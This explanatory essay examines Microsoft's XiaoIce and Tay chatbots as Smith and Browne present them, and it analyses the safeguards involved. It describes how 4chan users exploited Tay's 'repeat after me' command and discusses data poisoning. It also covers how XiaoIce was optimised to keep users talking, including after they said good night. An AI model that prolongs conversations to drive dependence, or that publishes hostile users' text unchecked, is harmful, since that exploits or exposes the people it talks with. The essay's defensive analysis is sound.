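# Smith and Browne on XiaoIce and Tay as lessons for AI design

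## What do Smith and Browne say about XiaoIce and Tay?

XiaoIce and Tay are chatbots that Microsoft built to talk with people for company and amusement. XiaoIce, whose name means "Little Ice" in Chinese, came out in China in May 2014 and drew a very large following there. Microsoft put Tay, XiaoIce's English-language counterpart, on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it about a day later, after users got it to post racist messages. In 2019 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and his colleague Carol Ann Browne described the two chatbots in a short passage of a book on technology and society. They drew two lessons, one about cultural norms and one about the safeguards AI needs.

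### The book and its argument

Smith and Browne (2019), in *Tools and Weapons*, argue that digital technology has become both a tool and a weapon, and that efforts to manage it must speed up because innovation will not slow down. They write in the introduction that any tool can do good or harm, as a broom can sweep the floor or hit someone over the head, and that a more powerful tool can do more of either. They conclude that companies that create technology must accept more responsibility for its effects, whether or not the law requires it. Governments must also regulate faster, because no major industry since the start of the industrial revolution has managed to regulate itself completely. Smith and Browne think governments are more likely to act too slowly than to regulate too much, which is what some technology executives worry about most.

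Smith, a lawyer, joined Microsoft in 1993 and became its general counsel in 2002, with the job of making peace with the governments that had brought antitrust cases against the company. He draws a good deal of the book's advice from those years. He recalls that Microsoft had to listen more and get better at "solving small problems before they grew out of control". Browne was a senior director of communications at Microsoft when the book came out. The "I" in the book is Smith.

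In *Tool Without A Handle*, former Microsoft employee Cosson compares Smith and Browne's book to the books political candidates publish, except that this one is for a corporation. Cosson mostly admires it but finds "a bit too much of the corporate communications polish" in places. That criticism is relevant to what Smith and Browne say about Tay, because they are a lawyer and a communications executive, not the chatbot's engineers, and both had a professional interest in how the public would remember Tay.

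### XiaoIce in China

Both systems are social chatbots, programs built to hold open-ended conversation and keep a user company rather than complete tasks. In *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2018) present XiaoIce as a companion meant to satisfy the human need for communication, affection and social belonging. At launch, Microsoft described Tay as an experiment in "conversational understanding" that would entertain people through "casual and playful conversation", as quoted by the technology site Thurrott. People could reach Tay on Twitter and on the messaging services Kik and GroupMe.

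Smith and Browne begin with XiaoIce's success. In a passage that Gizmodo Australia quoted, they write that XiaoIce "seems to have filled a social need" in China. People usually talked to it for "fifteen to twenty minutes" about their day, their problems and their hopes. It is unclear from the quoted sentence whether this is the length of one conversation or a daily total.

Smith and Browne then guess at a reason: "Perhaps she fills a need in a society where children don't have siblings?" They presumably have in mind China's one-child policy, which limited many couples to a single child from about 1980 to 2015. The idea is that people who grew up without siblings have fewer people to confide in, and a chatbot fills part of the gap. They offer this tentatively, and the quoted sentence includes no evidence for it. If the guess is right, a chatbot like XiaoIce should do noticeably worse in countries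 where most children have siblings.

Press reports gave conflicting figures for XiaoIce's users. GeekWire's article on the book gave six million, but not in a quotation, so the figure can't safely be attributed to the book. It is also lower than every other count. On the day Tay launched, Fortune (2016) reported 15 million people in China. Two days later Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research arm, wrote of "some 40 million people" in a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI systems. XiaoIce's designers later counted more than 660 million users since XiaoIce launched. GeekWire may have dropped a word from "six hundred million", which would be close to the designers' count, but that is a guess.

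### The American launch and the email about the name

Gadgets 360 printed the longest run of the book's own wording on what happened next. "The world's different taste in technology", Smith writes, became apparent when Microsoft brought XiaoIce to the United States in the spring of 2016 under the new name of Tay. (GeekWire has "tastes", so the press quotations are not exact to the letter.)

In Smith and Browne's account, Tay is XiaoIce renamed for another market; Smith calls the launch "the American debut of Xiaoice". Lee was more careful in 2016. He described Tay as a chatbot created for Americans aged 18 to 24, and as a first attempt to learn whether "an AI like this" would captivate people in "a radically different cultural environment". Microsoft was therefore already framing the episode in cultural terms three years before the book, but Lee did not claim that the two chatbots were one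 product. This matters to the whole argument, because the difference between the two publics is the obvious explanation for the opposite results only if Microsoft offered both the same thing. If Tay was a separately developed system with its own training data and filters, its failure could have come from the engineering as easily as from American tastes.

Tay's name caused the first trouble. Smith was at dinner on vacation when he found an email on his phone from a Beverly Hills lawyer who represented the singer Taylor Swift. The lawyer wrote that the name "Tay" "is closely associated with our client", and that Microsoft's use of it "created a false and misleading association" between the singer and the chatbot and broke federal and state laws. Microsoft's trademark lawyers disagreed. But the company "had not sought to pick a fight" with Swift, Smith writes, and according to Gizmodo Australia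 it immediately began to discuss a new name.

Most of the press coverage in September 2019 was about this email, and much of it wrongly said that Swift had threatened to sue. The Independent's *Taylor Swift ‘threatened to sue’ Microsoft over racist chatbot* reported that she had intended to take legal action. An Indian newspaper ran a wire story as *Taylor Swift once threatened to sue Microsoft over its bot* (The Pioneer, 2019), though the text mentioned no such threat. In the passages these outlets quote, Smith says only that the lawyer alleged violations of the law. Such a letter usually implies a possible lawsuit, so the headlines were not absurd, but Smith does not report a threat. The phrase "over racist chatbot" is worse, because readers will think Swift objected to the racism, when her lawyer objected to the name. Smith's is the only account of the exchange, as Swift did not respond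 when Gizmodo asked for comment and Microsoft declined to add anything.

The date of the email is also a little uncertain. The Fader's *Microsoft president claims Taylor Swift threatened to sue over racist chatbot, Tay* (2019), despite its headline, placed the complaint before the chatbot became notorious, and GeekWire placed it at launch, which is compatible. Smith gives no date in the quoted sentences, but he calls the name "just the start of our problems", and the lawyer was complaining about a use of the name that had already begun. Microsoft unveiled Tay on Wednesday 23 March, and an outside lawyer could hardly have objected to the name much earlier. The most likely order is launch, then email, then scandal, all within about a day.

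### The withdrawal and the two lessons

Tay's posts were the worse problem. GeekWire, paraphrasing the book, says Tay learned to interact from feedback in its conversations, and "pranksters" on Twitter used this to train it to make racist remarks. Fortune had already written of "Internet pranksters" in March 2016, many of them from the message boards 4chan and 8chan. "Pranksters" is a mild word for people who, as The Fader recounts, got a company's product to deny the Holocaust and endorse genocide. It also makes the attack sound like a joke that got out of hand, when it was a deliberate effort by hostile users, which a company can plan for.

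Accounts of how long Tay ran differ mostly because they measure different things. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) counts 16 hours between Tay's first and last messages, and more than 96,000 tweets in that time, or about a hundred a minute. The Fader gives "less than 18 hours". According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 6*, Microsoft removed Tay within 24 hours. Smith writes that the company had to withdraw it "in little more than a day". For the time Tay spent posting, 16 hours is the most precise figure and the one to use. Smith's looser phrase may include the time until Microsoft formally took the product off the market. Lee published the company's apology on Friday 25 March.

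Microsoft's next English-language chatbot had a different name, Zo, and avoided politics, race and religion. Gizmodo Australia dated Zo to 2018 and GeekWire repeated the date, but Microsoft released it in December 2016, nine months after Tay.

Smith writes that withdrawing Tay taught a lesson "not just about cross-cultural norms" but also about "the need for ...".

The cultural half of the lesson is harder to pin down because Smith does not define the norms he means. He may mean those behind the dispute with Swift over Tay's name, which, according to Gizmodo Australia, he took as an example of "differing cultural practices" in the United States and China. On that reading, part of the lesson concerns celebrities, trademarks and lawyers, and has nothing to do with the racist tweets. He may also mean the behaviour of users, since people in China told XiaoIce about their hopes and people in America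 taught Tay slurs. Smith may well have meant both, but the two problems call for different remedies. A company can deal with a contested name by hiring a trademark lawyer in each country before launch, but to deal with hostile users it has to change the product.

Smith's lesson about safeguards is plainer than his other lesson but less developed. His call for "stronger" safeguards implies that Tay had some, and Lee had written of "a lot of filtering" and stress tests before the launch. Smith does not name the safeguards that failed or the ones that would have helped. He also does not say whether XiaoIce had protections in China that Tay lacked in America, a comparison that would separate his two lessons.

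### The passage's place in the book

The passage on XiaoIce and Tay is more likely to come from chapter 14 of *Tools and Weapons*, "The United States and China: A Bipolar Tech World", than from chapter 11, which is about AI and ethics. According to one reader's notes on the book, chapter 14 argues that China has done more than protect itself and create parallel products, because those products meet the needs of Chinese consumers "in a way American products have not". Smith's remark about the world's different taste in technology fits that argument. The same reader's notes on AI ethics cover bias, Microsoft's six AI principles and its defence contracts, but don't mention Tay. Notes are selective, so this omission is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the wording of the passage.

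The 2021 paperback probably changed little in what Smith and Browne say about XiaoIce and Tay. They updated the book throughout for that edition and added three chapters, on cybersecurity, technology and nation-states, and the pandemic. Microsoft's page for the book lists cybersecurity, digital sovereignty and the pandemic among the new material. Chatbots appear in neither description. The press quotations all come from the first edition, so the Tay passage may have changed slightly in 2021.

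If the passage does stand in the chapter on China, its choice of detail makes sense. Smith and Browne needed an example of a product that one country loved and another did not. XiaoIce was an unusual one, because the familiar story is of American products failing in China, and here an American company's chatbot succeeded in China and failed at home. The length of the conversations, the lack of siblings and the quarrel over a name all help to show the difference between the two markets, while the mechanics of the attack on Twitter do not. The chapter's subject would also explain why the final sentence gives culture first, as the lesson the reader already expects, and then adds safeguards.

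## Does culture explain why XiaoIce thrived and Tay failed?

Smith and Browne's cultural lesson depends on XiaoIce and Tay having been much the same product, offered to two different publics. XiaoIce's designers, Zhou and colleagues, don't seem to have seen it that way. They list only China and Japan as markets for the version of XiaoIce that ran from August 2015 to August 2016, although Microsoft launched Tay during that period. They may have left Tay out because it was an embarrassment. But they also describe a system with a good deal of control over what it could say, which is a rival explanation for XiaoIce's success.

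### How XiaoIce produces a reply

XiaoIce has a fixed persona. On WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, it is an 18-year-old girl who is reliable, sympathetic, affectionate and funny. To choose this persona, the team collected the conversations of millions of people and labelled each person as "desired" or not, depending on whether their conversations contained swearing, bullying or inappropriate requests. Most of the desired users were young and female, so the team made XiaoIce a young woman. The team designed other personas for other regions.

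When a message comes in, the software first fills in what the user left out. If someone has been discussing the singer Ashin and writes "I don't like him", it replaces "him" with "Ashin". Classifiers then label the message's topic and the user's intention, mood and opinion, and add the age, gender and interests recorded in the user's profile. A second set of labels describes the reply that would suit both this user and the persona.

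Up to three generators then produce candidate replies. One searches a database of real exchanges, taken from the internet and from XiaoIce's own past conversations, and returns up to 400 candidates. Another, a neural network trained on the same database, generates up to 20 new ones. The third searches sentences from lectures and news reports, which cover subjects people rarely chat about. A ranking model scores all the candidates for how well they fit the last message, the conversation as a whole and the persona, and the software picks at random from those that score above a threshold. If no candidate passes, or if the user's message contains something improper, XiaoIce uses a reply a person wrote in advance.

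Zhou and colleagues model the whole conversation as a sequence of decisions, formally a Markov decision process. At each turn, a policy π selects an action, *a* = π(*s*), based on the state *s*, which consists of the conversation so far and the labels. The action can be a reply or a switch to one of 230 "skills", such as recommending a song or comforting someone after a break-up. The user's response provides the reward, and the aim is to find the policy that earns the most reward over the long run. In practice, the team used the mathematics as a guide to design and improved XiaoIce by trial and error, testing new parts on live users rather than training the whole system at once.

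### Conversation-turns per session

The reward is engagement, which the designers measure as conversation-turns per session (CPS), the average number of exchanges in one conversation:

CPS = total turns ÷ number of sessions

Zhou and colleagues report these figures for XiaoIce's six versions:

| Launched | Markets | CPS | Active users |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | China | 5 | 2.9 million |
| July 2014 | China | 7 | 5 million |
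| August 2015 | China, Japan | 19 | 20 million |
| August 2016 | China, Japan, US | 23 | 150 million |
| August 2017 | China, Japan, US, India, Indonesia | 23 | 500 million |
| July 2018 | China, Japan, US, India, Indonesia | 23 | 660 million |

By comparison, they put digital assistants at 1 to 3, and conversations between humans at 9 in their own user study.

A few long sessions can pull this average well above the length of most sessions. If three sessions run to 5, 14 and 50 turns, the CPS is 23, although two of the three are well below that. Without the longest session, the average would be 9.5, about the same as for two humans. A team can therefore raise its score by making many ordinary conversations a little better, or by keeping a few people talking for a very long time. The longest text conversation in the XiaoIce logs had 7,151 turns and lasted more than 29 hours. One session of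 that length would lift the average of a thousand sessions from about 16 to 23.

The team averages CPS over one to six months, partly so that tricks that only prolong a single chat don't raise the score. A bot that keeps asking what the user means can make one chat longer, but people won't come back to it. Averaging is a sensible precaution against boring users, but it doesn't address users who come back too much.

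The user figures also need care. Zhou and colleagues use "active users" to mean subscribed users, so their 660 million is closer to a count of sign-ups than of people who regularly talk to XiaoIce. BusinessLIVE's *Chatterbox China chatbots go rogue* (2017) reported 100 million users in China in August 2017, when the designers were counting 500 million across five countries. Another possible source for the six million users in GeekWire's article on the book is Nautilus' *Your Next New Best Friend Might Be a Robot* (2016), in which Yongdong Wang, the Microsoft manager in charge of XiaoIce, wrote that six million people had posted their conversations with it on social media.

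### Users, platforms and filters

Some Chinese users were clearly unkind to XiaoIce, which weakens one version of the cultural explanation, that Chinese users were kinder. In July 2014 a journalist from the newspaper Southern Weekly interviewed XiaoIce and asked why it didn't get angry when so many people insulted it. The team also sorted users by whether they swore or bullied, which makes sense only if a fair number did.

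Japan is a better test, because Microsoft launched XiaoIce there, under the name Rinna, months before it launched Tay. Rinna ran on the messaging service LINE, and Zhou and colleagues report that the shop coupons it sent led to purchases at a much higher rate than ordinary advertising did. They mention no scandal like Tay's, though as Microsoft employees they had little reason to discuss one at length. After Tay, Microsoft offered an American version on Facebook Messenger, presumably Zo, and one American kept a conversation going with it for almost 24 hours and 2,791 turns. One user is little evidence about Americans in general, and the designers don't break CPS down by country. But the design worked in Japan before Tay and found at least some devoted users in the United States afterwards, so American taste is unlikely to have been the main obstacle.

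The platform probably mattered more. Tay posted on Twitter, where anyone could see a successful provocation and try to outdo it, while XiaoIce did much of its talking in messaging apps. An ugly reply in a private chat reaches one person unless that person shares it. But being in public can't have caused Tay's failure on its own, because XiaoIce also had a large public presence on Weibo, a Chinese service much like Twitter. Microsoft Bing reported in 2014 that XiaoIce had more than 850,000 followers there and ranked as the top influencer. According to Wang, one of its Weibo posts set off more than 663,000 conversations.

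Users invited XiaoIce into 1.5 million chat groups in its first 72 hours, but the range of things it could say grew slowly. The 2014 version could only retrieve replies from a stock that the team had filtered. The August 2017 version added a neural network that writes new sentences. Like Tay, XiaoIce learned from its users, and by 2018, 70% of its replies came from its own earlier conversations. However, before an exchange could enter the database, the team's software checked that it fitted the persona and removed inappropriate content.

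Microsoft has partly acknowledged another kind of filtering. In November 2016, CNNMoney and China Digital Times reported that XiaoIce dodged questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre and about a mocking nickname for President Xi Jinping. When a message included the words "topple the Communist Party", XiaoIce replied that it would be stupid to answer because the user would take a screenshot. In *Microsoft Confirms Its Chinese-Language Chatbot Filters Certain Topics*, Lui (2016) reports that the company confirmed "filtering on a range of topics" but would not say which topics or whether they were political.

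Chinese censorship may also have protected XiaoIce. Santa Clara University's *Tay and Xiaoice have much to tell us* quotes Peter Bright of the technology site Ars Technica, who suggested that Chinese users restrain themselves for fear of losing their accounts. He added that nobody could teach XiaoIce about Tiananmen, because censors would delete the messages. Bright offered this as intuition, and it is convincing for political topics but less so for ordinary abuse, which plainly did reach XiaoIce.

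Even on politics the filters sometimes failed. In August 2017 the internet company Tencent removed two chatbots from its messaging app QQ: BabyQ, made by the Beijing company Turing Robot, and the QQ version of XiaoIce, which English-language reports called XiaoBing. Darrow (2017), in *Uh Oh*, relayed a Financial Times report that XiaoIce had told users its "China dream is to go to America". The "China dream" is Xi's slogan for strengthening the nation. Tencent confirmed the removal, according to SBS's *Chinese chatbots pulled after going rogue*. The motive is less certain, because Tencent did not mention the remarks and the evidence for the one about America comes from screenshots. Censorship is still by far the most likely reason, since BabyQ had answered "No" when asked whether it loved the Communist Party. The ban was probably temporary. The China Project's *Naughty chatbots and China’s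 smoke-filled room* (2017) described a suspension of unknown length, and Zhou and colleagues later listed QQ among XiaoIce's platforms.

The QQ episode is the best support for Smith and Browne's cultural lesson, though they don't use it. XiaoIce apparently lost its place on QQ, an app with more than 800 million users, because of a joke about moving to America that would have embarrassed nobody in the United States. Norms and laws differ between countries, so a company entering a new market has to find out which remarks would cause a disaster there. But this can't be why Tay failed, because Microsoft didn't need to study American culture to know that Americans would object to Holocaust denial.

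Tay collapsed so quickly because of organised attackers. XiaoIce faced plenty of individual teasing, but no campaign on that scale was reported, so nobody knows how its early version would have handled one. The two bots also differed in software, platform, public and legal setting, so it is impossible to say exactly how much each factor mattered. The most likely explanation is that Tay faced a coordinated attack in public with weaker control over its replies than XiaoIce had. National character explains little, though Chinese censorship probably made such an attack on XiaoIce less likely.

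### Do people confide in chatbots because they lack siblings?

The age of Chinese users gives some support to Smith and Browne's guess that XiaoIce filled a gap for children without siblings. Just Security cites a forecast in China Youth Daily that people aged 18 to 24 would make up about 65% of the country's market for AI companions by 2027. Nearly all of them were born under the one-child policy. But young adults are usually the first to adopt new apps, so the figure would probably be similar if the guess were wrong.

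The spread of companion chatbots outside China counts against the cultural explanation. XiaoIce's designers say they learned from SimSimi, a Korean chatbot that dates from 2002 and supports more than 80 languages, and from a Japanese chatbot called Panda Ichiro. They also note that XiaoIce closely resembles Replika, an American companion app. By 2026 New York and California both had laws on AI companions. Xin (2026) compares these laws with China's draft rules in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, and Caixin Global's *China Proposes Limits on AI Companion Apps to Curb Addiction* (2025) links the Californian rules to the deaths of users in the United States. The American laws suggest that companion chatbots don't appeal only to people who grew up under China's one-child policy.

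Older people in China also fit the guess poorly. Those over 60 were born before the one-child policy began, so many of them have brothers and sisters. Yet Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) quotes Wang Zhechen, a psychologist at Fudan University, who considers older adults and children the most likely to become attached to AI, because it is always available and endlessly patient, and never disagrees.

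Availability is a simpler explanation for XiaoIce's appeal than a lack of siblings, and it applies in every country. Yongdong Wang reported that conversations with XiaoIce peaked close to midnight, when friends are asleep. China Daily's *Boundaries set for AI companionship* (2026) describes a 27-year-old woman who was angry that a stranger had jostled her on the subway but contacted neither her boyfriend nor a friend about it, though she evidently could have. A lack of siblings may still add to the demand in China. To find out, researchers would have to compare only children with people of the same age and place who have siblings.

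### What the designers of XiaoIce optimised

Smith and Browne's passage treats XiaoIce as the success and Tay as the failure, so all its lessons come from Tay. Designers can also learn from XiaoIce that a social chatbot can harm people who like it and use it as intended, if its makers reward it for keeping them talking. Filters against racist language don't prevent this, because the conversation may contain nothing offensive.

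The incentive shows in how the team trained the ranking model. Human judges scored sample replies 0 if they were likely to end the conversation, 1 if they would probably keep it going, and 2 if they would delight the user and drive the conversation forward. In one example, the user has a stomach ache. Asking whether they have been drinking hot water scores 1, while "Come and talk to me, just distract yourself" scores 2. The second reply is warmer and may well be what the person wants, but someone with a bad stomach ache might be better off seeing a doctor.

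Another component changes the subject when the user seems bored, and in a month's trial it added half a turn to the average conversation. In one of the designers' examples, it introduces a new song just after the user has said he is going to bed. In another, a woman who has recently broken up with her boyfriend says good night in her first message, then talks for more than thirty turns as XiaoIce asks her question after question. Zhou and colleagues present this as a success and say that she regained her confidence, as she may have. They also warned that people "might become addicted after chatting with XiaoIce for a very long time". They set a 30-minute limit on each session and proposed that XiaoIce suggest sleep to anyone who starts a long chat at 2 a.m. These are real safeguards, but they limit conversation length, which the team used to judge everything else.

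Evidence of harm from such designs is still thin. Xinhua reports a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors in which over 60% had used AI and more than 20% said they only wanted to chat with AI, not with real people. The second figure is worrying, but the survey covered AI in general, and it can't show whether chatbots drew children away from other people or lonely children turned to chatbots.

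Without waiting for better evidence, five Chinese government agencies issued interim measures on human-like AI services on 10 April 2026, which took effect on 15 July. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the measures cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, but exclude customer service, work assistants and education. Article 10 forbids providers from making it a service's goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction, according to the law firm City-Yuwa's full translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Under this article, a company may still count turns per session but may no longer treat users' dependence as a sign that its product works.

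Several other articles cover matters that XiaoIce's designers had to decide themselves. Providers must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, whereas XiaoIce's limit was 30 minutes. When a user asks to leave, they must stop promptly and not try to prolong the conversation, though it is unclear whether "I'm going to bed" counts as asking to leave. They may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors, and need a guardian's consent to provide any other such service to children under 14. The measures also tell providers to guard their training data against poisoning, in which someone adds bad examples to corrupt the system. They ban content that violates "socialist core values", which protects the state from remarks like the one on QQ.

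Companies reacted before the deadline. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*, reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were withdrawing the custom companions that users had built on their chatbots, and Xinhua reported that Tencent's Yuanbao had also suspended such features. The measures cap fines at 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, so fear of fines is unlikely to be the reason. But regulators can also order a provider to shut a service down, and any service with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users must give them a safety assessment that covers how long people use it.

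## How was Tay abused, and which safeguards were missing?

Peter Lee apologised for Tay on 25 March 2016, two days after the launch. In Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), he wrote that the company had built filters into the chatbot, run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested it. Microsoft then chose Twitter because it wanted a massive number of users. On Twitter, Lee wrote, "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay". Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". Lee took full responsibility for the oversight but didn't say what it was.

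Lee did say the stress tests were meant "specifically to make interacting with Tay a positive experience". That is a sensible aim for an entertainment product, but people who are trying to enjoy a chatbot won't find out what it does for someone who wants to embarrass its maker. Lee also argued that the challenges of AI design are "just as much social as they are technical", and that no company can predict every misuse without learning from mistakes, often in public. This is true in general, but how far it excuses Microsoft depends on what the vulnerability was and whether the company had to learn about it publicly on Twitter.

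### Repeating and learning

Most accounts of Tay conflate two failures. The first is that Tay repeated what people told it to. If a user wrote "repeat after me" and then a slur, Tay tweeted the slur, but this could happen without changing its replies to anyone else. The second, the only one that would count as data poisoning, is that Tay learned from hostile users, so its replies to other people became worse.

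The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) used tweets and posts on 4chan's /pol/ board to piece together a timeline of how users got Tay to repeat their words. A thread about Tay opened on the board at 11:00 on 23 March, and for almost six hours users provoked the chatbot more or less at random. At about 16:50 someone discovered the "repeat after me" command by chance. Five minutes later another user posted instructions on 4chan, with an example showing that they worked. The Verge, quoted in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me*, searched Tay's tweets and found that copying accounted for "many of the bot's nastiest utterances".

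The evidence that Tay learned from the abuse is much weaker. Microsoft certainly designed Tay to learn. In *Let's Talk About Race*, Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor (2018) write that the software added users' conversations to Tay's main database, and they blame that text for much of the hate speech. O'Hara worked at Microsoft Research, so their description of the design deserves some weight. But it doesn't show that the abuse on 23 March changed what Tay said to other people that day. PCWorld reported this only as something "many believe". The blogger at Exploring Possibility Space also believed it at first, but looked for cases in which planted text came back later, found none and withdrew the claim.

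Tay also posted some offensive tweets without the command. It wrote that the comedian Ricky Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism", and when someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, it said the Holocaust was made up. Such replies may have come from Tay's original training, though people often cite them as proof that it had learned from trolls. New America notes that Microsoft had trained Tay before the launch on anonymised public data and material by professional comedians. A program that joins phrases by association could produce the Gervais reply from that material alone. Identifying the source would require using Microsoft's logs to compare Tay's answers to the same questions before and after the abuse.

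Repetition produced many of Tay's worst tweets. Learning from users is a plausible but unproven cause. This fits Lee's description of a specific vulnerability that engineers were fixing, which sounds more like a stray command than like learning from users, since Microsoft had built Tay to learn from them.

Microsoft has nevertheless explained the incident mostly as a result of Tay's learning. In its first statement, quoted by Snopes (2016), it attributed the inappropriate replies to the way Tay learned. Its later training page, *Prepare for the implications of responsible AI*, says users discovered that the chatbot "could learn from bigoted rhetoric". In a post on its Azure cloud service, Microsoft calls the attack an early example of data poisoning, but then describes users combining the repeat function with racist language, which isn't data poisoning.

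The repair depends on whether Tay only repeated slurs or also learned them. If it only repeated them, engineers could have deleted the "repeat after me" command and put the chatbot back online that evening. If it learned them, the slurs would still have been in its database after the command was gone, and Microsoft would have had to find and remove them or restore an earlier copy. Carefully reviewing everything Tay learned would not have stopped users from making it repeat slurs with the command.

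### Which safeguards would have helped?

An output filter checks each reply before the chatbot posts it, so it works whether the words came from a command, from learning or from the original training data. Tay apparently lacked the simplest kind, as Fortune reported that Microsoft seemed not to have blocked specific terms such as racial slurs. Model View Culture's *Artificial Intelligence and the Virtual/IRL Divide* quotes the bot maker Parker Higgins, who said "you just add one more line" to stop a bot from using slurs.

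This is compatible with Lee's claim of "a lot of filtering", because Tay did filter certain subjects. It had prepared answers about Eric Garner, who died in 2014 after a police officer put him in a chokehold, and a rule for Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in video games. Yet Tay called the game developer Zoë Quinn, one of Gamergate's main targets, a "stupid whore". Microsoft seems to have filtered the controversies it expected but not ordinary abuse.

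A list of banned words would still have let many offensive tweets through. "It was made up" contains no slur, and neither does "swag", which Tay wrote on pictures of Hitler. Rob Dubbin, who ran a Twitter bot called Olivia Taters, found that his bot kept producing tweets that got past his filters. He deleted the offensive ones by hand, according to Boing Boing (2016).

The best safeguard against a chatbot learning abuse from users is to have someone check what they write before the chatbot can repeat it, much as XiaoIce's team screened exchanges before reusing them. MIT Technology Review (2016) listed this among the obvious fixes, along with not letting Tay learn from any single user. It objected that such fixes don't address the root problem, which was that Tay didn't understand what it was saying. That was true of every chatbot in 2016, and it is a better argument for the fixes than against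 them, because a program that can't recognise Holocaust denial shouldn't publish strangers' sentences unchecked.

Adversarial testing, in which people attack a product before its release to find its weaknesses, would very probably have exposed the repeat command. Users with no inside knowledge found it in an afternoon. The trick was also older than Tay, as the blogger at Exploring Possibility Space showed by finding "repeat after me" rules written for ALICE, a much earlier chatbot. He guessed that Tay's developers had added the command for their own use and forgotten to remove it, which would make the failure one of ordinary quality control. He acknowledged that he had no access to the code. But whatever the command's origin, a tester who tried the tricks that worked on older bots would have caught it.

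Microsoft could also have started smaller. The technology analyst Azeem Azhar suggested that staff could have approved Tay's replies by hand for the first few days, even if that slowed it down. Tay posted about a hundred tweets a minute, too many for one person to police in Dubbin's way, but Microsoft could have afforded a team. Someone who spends five seconds on each tweet can check twelve a minute, so a shift of nine people could have read everything Tay wrote, at least at its average rate. Microsoft could have reduced that number by inviting fewer users.

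A quick way to switch off Tay, or just one of its features, would have limited the damage from either failure. Microsoft could take Tay down, but Tay kept tweeting for hours after instructions for abusing it appeared publicly on 4chan. Microsoft seems to have had nobody monitoring Tay who had the authority to act.

Tay's accidental return shows that a chatbot needs safeguards even when it is offline. On 30 March 2016 the account came back online and tweeted "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second, filling the feeds of more than 200,000 followers, as Fortune reported. It also tweeted about smoking marijuana in front of the police. In a statement quoted in NDTV's *Microsoft's AI Chatbot Tay Messes Up Again on Twitter*, Microsoft said it had "inadvertently activated" Tay during testing. The company made the account private.

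Nobody had attacked Tay this time. The repeated sentence looks like a prepared reply to users who send too many messages, and since Tay was partly talking to itself, it probably triggered its own warning repeatedly. If so, one of the chatbot's safeguards caused the flood. A cap on tweets per minute or a test version disconnected from the public account would have stopped it. Five days earlier, Microsoft had promised to bring Tay back only when it was confident it could better anticipate malicious intent, so even a harmless mistake looked careless.

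### Zo and the cost of blunt filters

Microsoft was more cautious with Tay's successor, Zo, which avoided politics, race and religion. This removes many opportunities for a scandal, but it also makes for a worse companion, because a filter on a subject blocks it regardless of why someone raised it. A chatbot that avoids religion turns away a girl who says her classmates bully her for being Muslim, as well as someone who insults Muslims. Such filters most often fail people whose everyday problems involve race or religion.

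Schlesinger and colleagues show that the same thing happens with single words. One public filter for Twitter bots throws out any tweet that contains a banned string of letters, even inside a longer word. Its maker, Kazemi, accepted that this would block "homogenous" and "Pakistan", because he would rather lose some harmless words than let a slur through. That is a reasonable trade for a hobbyist's joke bot, but in a product meant to talk with millions of people, it makes "an entire country and diaspora invisible", as Schlesinger and colleagues put it.

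They would rather train chatbots on a wide range of real conversations about race, so that the software can discuss the subject instead of avoiding it. This is a better long-term aim, but better training data wouldn't have stopped Tay from repeating a slur on command. Zo's restrictions are easier to defend as an emergency measure in 2016, when Microsoft had no reliable way to judge a whole conversation, than as a finished design for a social chatbot.

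### Who was to blame?

Lee blamed a coordinated attack, while Smith and Browne blamed "pranksters". The 4chan posts partly support Lee's account, since users shared a method and encouraged each other to use it. But the coordination was loose, and the attack took no technical skill because users only had to type three words.

People who made Twitter bots had little sympathy for Microsoft. Schlesinger and colleagues describe their "profound disbelief" that the company had apparently not used a word filter. Caroline Sinders, whom New America quotes, called a bot that people can teach to be racist "a design flaw". Quinn said that designers who don't ask how someone could use their product to hurt people have failed. On the other side, Alex Champandard, an AI researcher with his own Twitter bot, said in Popular Science's *Here's How We Prevent The Next Racist Chatbot* that people could get most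 reply bots to produce inflammatory tweets and that the owners couldn't control this. He was probably right about the bots of the time, but if most reply bots had this weakness, Microsoft should have expected it in Tay.

Scherer (2016), in *Tay the Racist Chatbot*, considered who should be legally responsible. He noted that the press mostly blamed the trolls, and he saw some reasons for leniency towards designers. Rules of politeness vary between cultures and change over time, so nobody can program them all in advance, and a system that can't learn bad things may not learn good ones either. But blaming users is also difficult. It may be impossible to trace where a system learned something, some users may have taught it unknowingly, and if thousands of people each contributed a little, it seems unfair to hold any one of them liable. Scherer therefore expected the law to give developers "some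 duty to safeguard against the 'corruption' of the systems they design".

His argument assumes that Tay learned to be offensive, and it changes if Tay mostly repeated what users wrote. Each repeated slur has one identifiable author, who chose every word, so the problem of tracing it disappears and the case against the users is stronger. The case against Microsoft is no weaker, because letting strangers publish any sentence under its name is a simpler mistake than releasing software that learns something unexpected.

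### Microsoft's 2019 security paper

In February 2019, seven months before *Tools and Weapons* came out, Microsoft announced a paper called *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning at Microsoft*. In the announcement, Microsoft treated trolling as a security problem and said companies must protect their AI from "abuse, trolling, and extraction". It warned that machine learning models mostly can't tell malicious input from input that is merely unusual. Attackers don't have to break into a dataset they can freely contribute to, and with enough bad examples, "low-confidence malicious data becomes high-confidence trusted data".

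That is a good description of what many people think happened to Tay, but the announcement doesn't name Tay. Nor do Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), in *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, a companion guide for Microsoft's security reviews. They call data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning at the time, and list questions that engineers should answer about a product. Several would have been useful in March 2016:

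- Does the system train on what users type, and how does the team check that input?
- Can the team return to an earlier version if someone contaminates the data?
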